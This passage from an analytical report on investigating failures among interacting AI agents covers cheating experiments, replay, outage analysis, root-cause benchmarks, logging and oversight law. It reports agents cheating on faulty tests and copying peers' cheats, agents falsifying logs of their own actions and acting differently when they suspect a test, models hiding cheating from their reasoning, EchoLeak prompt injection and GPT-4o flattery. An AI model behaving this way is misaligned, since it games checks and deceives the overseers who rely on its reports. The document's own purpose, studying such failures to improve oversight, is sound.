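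Telling agents that a cheat had been rejected only partly deterred them from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that examples are so powerful because they signal that cheating is permitted and show how to do it.

Four of Vaid's groups, from three experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, come close to a test of how these reasons interact. Of the agents that had neither an example nor a notice that passing code would be accepted, 6% cheated. With only the notice, 44% did, with only the example, 64%, and with the example, the notice and an "accepted" label, 96%. The contrast is

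0.96 − 0.44 − 0.64 + 0.06 = −0.06

which is well within the range of chance for groups of this size. So the example and the approval each had a large effect of their own, and there is no sign that one made the other redundant. But these numbers couldn't have revealed a synergy, because even a rate of 100% in the last group would have left the contrast slightly below zero. The groups also differed in other ways, since the agents with only the notice worked alone. An investigator who wants to detect synergy should choose tasks on which each factor alone has only a modest effect.

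Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted files, because Vaid assigned only the first cheater's neighbours to see a cheat. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task.

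The experiments make it more credible that cheating spread on OpenAI's message board, but they don't show how much of the cheating spread that way. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the agents were given the file rather than having to look for it. A more direct test would be to restore OpenAI's agents to the moment before they first read about the attack and remove the messages about it for half of them.

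### Simulated populations

If investigators can't restore the original agents, they can build a simulated population of stand-ins that follow similar rules and exchange similar messages. The stand-ins may be language models, as in Vaid's networks, or simple programs. Investigators adjust the population until its behavior matches the record, then change one rule and see what happens. Very different populations may fit the same record because investigators, unlike engineers who simulate power grids, have no physical laws to narrow down the rules.

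The rise in participation during the attack on Hugging Face, from about 20% to over 90%, shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that agents copy one another, so that the share taking part, p, grows in proportion both to those who have joined and to those who haven't:

rate of growth = k × p × (1 − p)

This produces an S-shaped curve,

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the moment when half have joined. If the rise from 20% to 90% took four hours, k is about 0.9 per hour.

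Now suppose that the agents ignore one another. Each has an impossible task and eventually gives up on honest methods, most of them around t₀. If the times at which they give up follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the share taking part follows exactly the same formula with the same k, so no amount of data on participation could distinguish the two populations.

The two explanations do make different predictions about other things. If agents copy one another, closing the board early would have stopped the rise; otherwise, it would have made no difference. Agents that copy should also tend to join soon after reading about the attack, so traces that show what each agent read, and when, can help investigators choose between the explanations. One agent's remark that its peers were attacking and that "we should continue" is evidence of copying, at least for that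 agent. If investigators can't tell which explanation is right, they can still look for remedies that would work under every explanation that fits the evidence. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped under both explanations here.

### What replay cannot bring back

Companies retire models, so an investigator may have to rerun the interaction with a substitute, which may behave completely differently. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated almost every time in response to an accepted cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An investigator who substituted one for the other would reach the opposite conclusion about whether cheating spreads.

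Outside services can also respond differently when a run is replayed. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but refused the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Investigators can give the agents the recorded responses instead, but these cover only the requests the agents made in the original run. Once a changed run diverges from the original, the agents soon make requests that have no recorded response.

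Missing participants cause a similar difficulty. If another company's agent took part and its owner won't cooperate, investigators can replay its recorded messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes this approach for conversations with people, where the researchers change one of the model's replies and then repeat what the user went on to say. This shows how the change affects the model if the other side behaves as before, but in a failure caused by interaction, the other side's response to the change is often what matters. For example, if a replay of the booksellers' case changed profnath's rule but repeated bordeebook's recorded prices, bordeebook would still ask $23.7 million.

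Finally, agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. An old date or an unreachable website could reveal that an episode is a replay, and OpenAI's agents had already based much of their behaviour on what they believed about the grader. A placebo doesn't solve this, because if suspicion makes agents behave well both with and without the suspected message, the two groups will look alike and the message will seem harmless. Investigators should therefore begin by replaying the episode unchanged. If 62 unchanged runs produce no failures, the failure rate in the replay is probably below 5%. In that case, either the original failure was rare or the replay lacks something that helped cause it.

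## How can investigators find an explanation nobody has proposed?

Replay can only test an interaction that someone already suspects, and there are usually far too many possible interactions to test them all. The 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's message board form

1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs

and about 287 million groups of three. An investigator who spent one minute on each pair, eight hours a working day, would need about six years. A computer could test every pair, but a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm would flag about 36,000 of them even if none mattered. The pairs also leave out factors that are not agents, such as the impossible tasks. So investigators have to start from a few ideas, and those ideas largely decide what they find.

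### Why people search narrowly

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight rest on the assumption that causes lead to accidents in a linear way, though several lines of cause and effect may combine. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that those causes then become the problems people fix. An investigator following such a manual would struggle to explain the case of the Amazon booksellers, where the causes form a loop.

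Investigators also have to stop somewhere, because every cause has earlier causes. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stopping point arbitrary. Jens Rasmussen, who introduced AcciMap, described the usual stopping points in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). People stop when the evidence runs out, when they find something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. Each of these is likely to stop investigators before they reach an unfamiliar interaction between two companies' agents. Investigators also run out of time. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, respondents described their staffing as rather scarce.

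People have trouble noticing that a possibility is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. People who saw the full tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a tree without several of the main branches and should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but they gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

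Once people have an explanation, hindsight bias makes it look obvious. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely from the facts they had read, even when it was false, and mostly didn't realise that being told had influenced them. Similarly, an investigator with a plausible explanation for an accident will find that the evidence seems to have pointed to it all along.

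### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares suffered the worst losses in their history. The stock market rose on two of the worst days. These funds bought some shares and sold others short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later. With equal amounts on each side, a fund should gain or lose little when the market rises or falls. The funds kept their holdings and programs secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT had access to neither when they wrote *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007).

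They simulated a simple strategy that anyone could run on public prices. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. The amount it puts into share i is proportional to

w = −(R − M) ÷ N

where R is that share's return on the previous day, M is the average return of all the shares, and N is their number. If the average share rose 1%, the strategy sells short one that rose 3% and buys an equal amount of one that fell 1%. It makes money when prices that have moved apart come back together.

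Khandani and Lo ran this simulation on US share prices from 1995 onwards. The average daily profit shrank from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds with similar strategies would have needed to borrow increasing amounts to maintain their returns. The simulation then lost 1.16% on 7 August 2007, 2.83% on 8 August and 2.86% on 9 August, and gained 5.92% on 10 August. In 2006 its daily return had typically varied by only about half a percentage point. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every dollar of its own would have lost a quarter of its money over the three losing days.

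The simulation did not use any fund's proprietary program, so a bug at one fund could not explain the simulated losses. A market crash could not explain them either, because the worst losses came both when the market rose and when it fell. Bad news about particular companies should have changed their prices permanently, but most of the loss reversed on 10 August. Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had closed similar portfolios in a hurry. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the ones it has sold short, which pushes their prices up. Any other fund with the same positions loses on both sides, whatever formula it used to choose them, and may have to close them too. The first seller probably needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk after losses in an unrelated market.

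In a 2011 follow-up, Khandani and Lo simulated five portfolios based on common measures, such as a company's share price relative to its earnings, and used records of individual trades. They found signs of selling from July onwards, with a burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. A simulated firm that stood ready to buy and sell also lost money that week, which suggests that real firms like it withdrew, as such firms later did in the flash crash.

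This supports the explanation only indirectly, and nobody has publicly established who sold first. Sias, Turtle and Zykaj (2016) found in *Hedge Fund Crowds and Mispricing* that hedge funds' share portfolios generally had little in common, which is evidence against crowding as a general rule. But they relied on quarterly filings, which omit short sales and would miss a sale and recovery within one week.

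Researchers without access to companies' traces could try the same approach with AI agents. They could run a simple agent built on a popular model and see whether it fails at the same moments as the agents they can't inspect.

### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. The table draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

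| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov. | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | Two software bugs, one of them unnoticed for three months |
| 13 Nov. | Federal Aviation Administration | Aircraft communications and radar data, which stopped departures for over four hours | A router fault in Arkansas |
| 16 Nov. | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
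| 16 Nov. | United Airlines | Applications for pilots | A technical problem |
| 17 Nov. | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 Nov. | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical problem |
| 17 Nov. | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected a common cause. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws, including serious ones in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organisations have been hurrying to patch them. A rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which an unnamed congressional official blamed attempts "to push through a lot of patches all at once". This third-hand evidence doesn't support such a confident headline.

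The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) ruled out a coordinated attack, as far as officials could tell. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He also told the hearing that the rate of patching was increasing (Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*), and had said the day before that patching on a "much larger scale" lay behind the disruptions. These statements are compatible because officials were denying that one attacker had caused the outages, whereas hurried patching would be a common cause of otherwise separate failures.

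The evidence for that common cause is thin. Only the NSA's outage has an official link to security patches. Clayton said some systems had failed to restart after PHP patching. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage and traced one of the bugs to a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. A router fault doesn't obviously fit the theory. An urgent patch for Java, another widely used language, came out only on 17 November, too late to explain most of the outages on the list.

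Microsoft, Apple and the NSA were all changing their systems, which is normal. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that changes to a running system cause about 70% of outages. At that rate, about five of any seven outages would involve a change even without AI. To support the theory, an investigator would have to show that the changes that failed were patches for flaws found by AI, and that the organisations had tested them less than usual. Each organisation presumably has records of this, but they are private, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US body meant to examine major incidents, has no members.

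### Could it have been chance?

Suppose that major outages are independent and happen once a week on average. The chance of exactly k in a given week is then

e⁻¹ ÷ k!

and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, which looks like strong evidence of a common cause. But people noticed this week because it was bad. The chance that at least one week in a year has five or more is

1 − (1 − 0.00366)⁵² ≈ 17%

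If any seven days in a row count, and not just calendar weeks, the chance is a little under half.

The rate of one a week is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At two a week, the chance of a year without such a week would be only about 6%. The answer also depends on which outages are counted. The table lists seven, and at one a week the chance of seven or more in some week of the year is only about 1 in 230. However, United's problem lasted half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights. In a quiet week, it and Marriott's sign-in problem might not have made the list. A fair test would first define a major outage and then apply that definition to several earlier years. Even a tiny probability would show only that the outages were connected somehow, not whether the link was patches, a shared supplier or something else.

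### Ways to widen the search

Khandani and Lo began with an odd market-wide pattern, in which balanced portfolios were losing money while share prices in general held up. Investigators of agents can also start with overall patterns, by comparing totals with what they would expect if the agents were not affecting one another. On OpenAI's message board, agents discussed unsolved tasks far more than solved ones. A pattern like that narrows the search, so investigators don't have to guess which of the 719,400 pairs matter. They need a record of normal behaviour to recognise what is odd.

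Investigators can also get ideas from a list of hazards that engineers made before the accident, when hindsight could not influence them. STPA produces such lists. The survey of Swedish investigators found that they made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits. But a list can also narrow the search, as the missing branches did for the car. One precaution is to ask, before accepting any item on the list, what evidence the accident would have left if the true cause were not on it.

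Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the explanations and evidence in a table, then look for evidence that contradicts each explanation instead of evidence that supports a favourite. Apple's update, for example, fits both chance and rushed patching, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. The method also can't supply an explanation that nobody has entered in the table.

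Separate teams might find a new explanation, but only if they think differently. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) examines the death of a Swedish heart patient whom doctors had moved to another intensive care unit because beds were running short. The hospital investigated for four months, the health regulator for 24, and the national accident investigation authority for 33. All three concluded that the causes were departures from normal practice, close to the death in time and place. Wrigstad and colleagues had expected three bodies with different purposes to give different explanations. The shared conclusion may be right, but the three inquiries had so many assumptions in common that their agreement is weak evidence for it.

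Teams should differ in their methods, in the records they examine and, if they use AI, in the models they run. An outsider who examined a different kind of record discovered Navinder Sarao's spoofing after the official inquiry had missed it. Investigators can also look for their own blind spots. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) describes workshops at a Swedish air traffic organisation in which investigators used discussion cards to identify constraints on their own inquiries. Participants know these constraints well, but they may find it harder to name an assumption they all share.

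Public data lets people whom nobody would have put on a team test their ideas, as Michael Eisen did with Amazon's prices. More public data about outages may become available. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told the November hearing that the government would discuss with companies whether they should warn customers of major upgrades. If companies made these warnings public, anyone could compare all the upgrades, including those that caused no trouble, with later outages.

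### AI systems that propose causes

Engineers have begun to use AI to diagnose failures in cloud services, where a fault in one program produces symptoms in many others. OpenRCA, a common benchmark, contains 335 such incidents. For each incident, an AI system receives measurements and logs covering half an hour and has to identify one or more of three things: the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, tested five models on every incident and found that they got everything right in 3.9% to 12.5% of cases. In November, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, reported about 10.5% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked from a summary of the unusual signals.

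The models make some of the same mistakes as people. In 40% of the 1,675 runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the model mistook a symptom for the cause, and in 64% it ignored relevant components or measurements. In 71% it read a meaning into the data that was not there. When the researchers told one model to write down a hypothesis for each kind of measurement, it searched more widely but diagnosed no better, because it still misread what it found.

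Part of the problem is the information the models receive. In one set of incidents from a bank's systems, Lee and colleagues found that the summary almost always included the faulty component among the candidates, but that component had the most extreme reading only 8% of the time. One memory measurement counted as abnormal in 97% of fault-free periods because the software compared it with only the previous few minutes. The researchers gave a small model data on how often each signal looked abnormal in ordinary operation and trained it to correct its own bad decisions. It then diagnosed 48.7% of the bank's incidents, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system with a larger model.

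Models can also learn from past failures. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), a model used the correct answers to derive rules from its failures on one installation of an online shop. On a second installation, the rules raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 14% to 36%. But both installations had the same design and the same types of fault, so the result shows that models can learn to recognise familiar causes, which is a different skill from thinking of new ones.

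Scores are higher when agents can choose what to inspect. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two practice systems, and the best scores were 78% on the first and 68% on the second. GPT-5 scored the 68% but solved none of the hardest faults on that system. On the first system, it gave the right answer without supporting evidence in about a third of all cases. The researchers audited 100 such investigations by three models, and 73 had stopped at a log message that showed the symptom. Agents sometimes ignored missing logs from a failed component, much as FirstEnergy's operators had taken the absence of alarms to mean that all was well.

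A more basic limitation of these benchmarks is that they give models a fixed list of possible faults, so a model can't propose an explanation that nobody has thought of. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that ability. It gives models incident reports from five real cloud services and asks for the cause in free-form text, though engineers had already identified all of those causes. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk about using AI on real incidents, an Anthropic engineer described AI as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from correlations.

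A model that is usually wrong can still help an investigator if its ideas are easy to test. The model could propose fifty explanations, each with an observation that would refute it. People could discard most of them by checking the records, then test the few that remain by replaying the failure. Nobody yet knows how often such a list would contain the right answer when no human had thought of it. To measure this, researchers would need failures whose explanations have never been published, because a model asked about August 2007 has probably been trained on Khandani and Lo's paper.

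## What has to be recorded before anything fails?

Investigators can check an explanation only against existing records, and by the time anyone suspects that an interaction between agents caused a failure, it is too late to start recording. Companies that run AI agents therefore have to decide what to record before they know how the agents will fail.

### Records for a single agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the organisation behind it. They sort causes into three kinds. System factors stay the same from one task to the next, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one task, such as a vague request, a broken tool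 or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes that lead most directly to the harm, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, making a bad choice or carrying out a good one badly. They use "cognitive" only for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

Each kind of cause requires different records. Some of these records are too sensitive for an incident report, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep them and show them to investigators on request.

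| Records | Causes they help to test | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three kinds | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors | Exact version of the model and system, harmless settings, links to public documents | Training details, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version for reruns |
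| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's version, what it can do, and who may use it | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders can't tell from public accounts whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These are different errors and may need different fixes. Copilot's input, its written reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences would help to show which one occurred.

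The log of changes can matter just as much. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. Testing that suspicion requires knowing exactly which changes went into each version.

### When the cause lies between agents

The framework examines one agent at a time. If the Amazon booksellers profnath and bordeebook had each applied it, profnath's analyst would have found a sound rule, a working tool, correct arithmetic and one contextual oddity, the rival's very high price. Bordeebook's analyst would have found the same, with profnath's price as the oddity. Both reports would have been accurate, but neither would have described the loop between the two pricing rules. Ezell and colleagues accept that their list of factors is incomplete,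 but they don't discuss interactions between agents as a limitation.

To find a loop like this, someone has to join the two companies' records, which takes information that neither company needs for its own purposes. The most basic information is an identifier that links each action to an agent and its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching such identifiers to agents' outputs, along with details such as who developed the agent and whether a person or another agent launched it. With identifiers, Hugging Face would have known in July 2026 whether it faced one intruder or hundreds, and who operated them. But agents that have escaped their operator's controls are the least likely to carry identifiers, and malicious users can remove them. A website could refuse agents without identifiers only if it could distinguish those agents from people.

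Each request also needs an identifier that stays with it as it passes from one company to the next. Under a web standard called Trace Context, the first program gives the request a random number. Every later program copies that number into its log and passes it on with the number of its own step, so an investigator can reassemble the steps into a tree. If one company drops the number, the investigator can't use it to connect the later steps to the earlier ones. The method also doesn't record how agents influence each other without sending requests, as the booksellers did by reading prices on a public page.

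When agents influence each other through a shared resource, such as a price list, a database or a message board, investigators need the history of that resource. The simplest way to record it is to number every version and log which version each agent read. If the last version of a file an agent read before acting was version 41, the changes in version 42 can't have prompted the action.

Both the sender and the receiver of a message should keep a copy, because the copies may differ. Software between them may shorten or filter a message, and some messages never get through. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear them. An investigator with only the sender's copy would assume that the report had arrived.

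Finally, each log needs the exact versions of the model and its instructions, since a company can change either without changing the product's name. In May 2025 someone edited the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which then brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Another company whose agent dealt with Grok that day would have seen only the strange behavior.

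### When clocks disagree

Suppose a supplier's agent deals with a retailer's agent, and the retailer's clock is two seconds slow. The supplier's agent announces a price rise. The retailer's agent predicts more rises and places a rush order. The table gives the times in seconds after 14:00.

| Event | True time | Supplier's log | Retailer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends the price rise | 5.0 | 5.0 | |
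| Retailer receives it | 5.1 | | 3.1 |
| Retailer sends the rush order | 6.2 | | 4.2 |
| Supplier receives it | 6.3 | 6.3 | |

If each company logs only what its own agent sends, the combined record shows the rush order at time 4.2 and the price rise at time 5.0. The order then seems to have caused the rise, so an investigator may recommend changing the wrong agent.

If the companies also log what they receive, the error is obvious, because the price rise reaches the retailer 1.9 seconds before the supplier sends it. The four logged times even reveal how far apart the clocks are:

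[(3.1 − 5.0) + (4.2 − 6.3)] ÷ 2 = −2.0 seconds

Computers set their clocks over the internet with the same calculation. It assumes that both messages took equally long to arrive. Together they took

(6.3 − 5.0) − (4.2 − 3.1) = 0.2 seconds

so even if one message accounted for the whole delay, the estimate would be off by at most 0.1 seconds. The rush order therefore left between 6.1 and 6.3, after the price rise.

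Agents can also record the order of events without a clock. In a method the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1978, each program keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and sends the current number with each message. The recipient raises its own counter above that number unless it is already higher. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect, although a lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another.

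Regulators of markets and power grids have relied on accurate clocks instead. EU rules in force since 2018 require the fastest trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. The limit is a millisecond for other trading programs and a second for trades made by voice. American brokers' computers are allowed an error of 50 milliseconds. After the 2003 blackout, the task force recommended synchronised recorders, and the US grid standard now allows an error of 2 milliseconds. Two recorders that meet this standard will put events in the right order if the events are more than 4 milliseconds apart.

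The faster the systems react, the more accurate their clocks must be. A trading program may respond within microseconds, but an agent built on a language model usually needs a large fraction of a second or more. The brokers' 50-millisecond tolerance would therefore be tight enough for most agents, and ordinary internet time services can usually keep clocks within it. Even a much less accurate clock would have helped the investigators of the OpenAI traces, who had to estimate when each action took place.

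### Records that agents cannot change

Accurate clocks are little help if agents can rewrite the log. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions in July 2026. The software around an agent should therefore write the log entries, and the agent should be unable to log in to the machine that stores them.

A company can also make later changes detectable. For each entry, its software calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

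hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the fingerprint function. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the company deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider every hour, neither its agents nor its staff can quietly rewrite anything older. The deposits would also show that a log had existed. The panel on the Spanish blackout had nothing like this when the owners of certain generators told it that they had no fault records.

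Fingerprints don't help if the software wrote a false entry or never wrote one. The best protection is a second record kept by someone else. Chan and colleagues point out that the company running an agent and the provider of a tool could both keep logs. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the testing service has no record of it, the investigator can start with that mismatch.

Even a perfect copy of an agent's written reasoning may mislead, because the reasoning may leave out what drove the action. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and co-authors (2023), who gave language models sample questions for which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A and gave justifications that didn't mention the pattern. Training can make this worse. Researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without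 writing about it. So an investigator should also find out whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning during training. Investigators can still use that reasoning as an account of why the agent acted, and can check it against the agent's inputs and actions or test it by replay.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These include systems that screen job applicants or control the safety of certain products. The provider that develops a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep technical documentation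 for ten years.

None of these duties applies yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) also exempts most systems on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

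The rules will be of limited use for investigating interactions between systems. They specify minimum log contents, such as when each use began and ended, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, the Act describes what the logs are for but doesn't mention clock accuracy or identifiers that would match one company's log to another's. Providers must have written agreements with the suppliers of their models and tools about information and technical access. These could cover logs, but they don't apply to agents run by parties with no such agreement, which a provider's own agent may encounter online. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category, as the booksellers' pricing programs would have.

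Six months may be too short as well. The fourth incident that Anthropic found dates from January 2026, and its staff came across it in August. The Act would not have covered those tests, but a company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have had nothing left to find. (Duties to report serious incidents are separate.)

### Shared formats

Companies can combine their logs more easily if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, is developing naming conventions for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. It warns that the provider named in a log may not be the real one, because many services have interfaces compatible with OpenAI's.

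The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for a company that sells AI monitoring software, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. The conventions also cover MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, including how to pass a request's identifier across that connection.

A more serious problem for investigators is that recording message contents and the system prompt is optional. A company that keeps the defaults will know which model its agent called, when, and how many tokens went in and out, but not what the agent read. Chen and colleagues' method was much worse at finding the responsible step without the agents' inputs, and the default log would omit the outputs too.

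### What recording costs

Text is cheap to store. If the roughly 1,300 traces in the OpenAI investigation averaged 5 million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they would fill 26 gigabytes. Storing them would cost $2.60 a month at 10 cents per gigabyte, which is a high estimate, whereas the computing needed to analyse them was worth about $400,000.

Careless logging can make storage far more expensive. An agent's software usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. If a run has 1,000 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the finished trace has a million tokens, or 4 megabytes, but saving the full input of every step would take about 500 million tokens, or 2 gigabytes. Storing each piece once and referring back to it avoids this duplication. Copies of the agents' surroundings take more space. At $0.10 per gigabyte per month, a 10-gigabyte snapshot for each of 20,000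 agents would cost $20,000 a month, so it is better to record changes to shared resources than to copy everything.

Privacy is a stronger objection. As agents take over more of people's correspondence, shopping and work, records of the agents' actions will reveal more about users' lives, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use those records for surveillance. Business customers often demand that AI companies keep none of their data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, and offered to store nothing for some customers. They recommend a similar arrangement, in which companies keep data for a standard period and extend it after an incident or for riskier work such as financial decisions.

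That works when someone notices the failure promptly and knows which agents took part. Some companies may not realise they played a role, and they would delete their logs on schedule. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, more than 30 days before Hugging Face shut out the intruders. One compromise is to delete the contents of messages early but keep identifiers, times, versions and fingerprints for years. Investigators could still work out whose agents had interacted and in what order, though often not why they acted as they did. Even this record would reveal who deals with whom, so companies would have to restrict access to it.

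Logs are also a security risk, because they collect passwords, customer data and details of a company's defences in one place. Removing passwords before storage is an obvious precaution, but it can make records from different companies harder to connect. In July, login credentials connected OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's.

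## Who can make companies and governments hand over evidence?

A company can keep complete logs and still refuse to show them to anyone. The panel on the Spanish blackout never received some of the records it asked for, and the three outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. How much an investigating body can learn and share depends on its power to compel evidence, its independence, its technical access, the protection from blame it can offer witnesses, and its duty to publish.

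### Air accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for such a body. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and at most three may belong to one party. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, test parts and take possession of wreckage, and it must publish its reports. It can make recommendations but can't fine anyone or change a rule. The transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to the department.

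The board has only about 400 employees, so it gets much of its expertise through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose people or products were involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend specialists. The parties help to collect and check facts and may propose findings, but the board's own staff analyse the evidence and its members decide on the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The system's weakness, which RAND researchers pointed out when they reviewed it for the board in the late 1990s, is that the companies that know most about the aircraft are often the ones that victims' families will sue.

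ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, requires countries to investigate accidents solely to prevent future ones, and to keep any proceedings about blame or liability separate. Its rules say authorities should withhold witness statements and cockpit recordings from uses outside the investigation unless the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages.

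These rules protect the inquiry more than the people involved. Claimants can still use the facts investigators collected, and prosecutors can gather their own evidence. Three years after Germany published its report on the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Witnesses who know this may still be careful about what they say.

Europe's grid panels have a narrower legal basis, a 2017 EU regulation on operating electricity grids. It requires an expert investigation after a severe incident and binds grid operators, but the panels can't summon or fine power station owners. This limit helps explain the gaps in the evidence on the Spanish blackout.

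### The Cyber Safety Review Board

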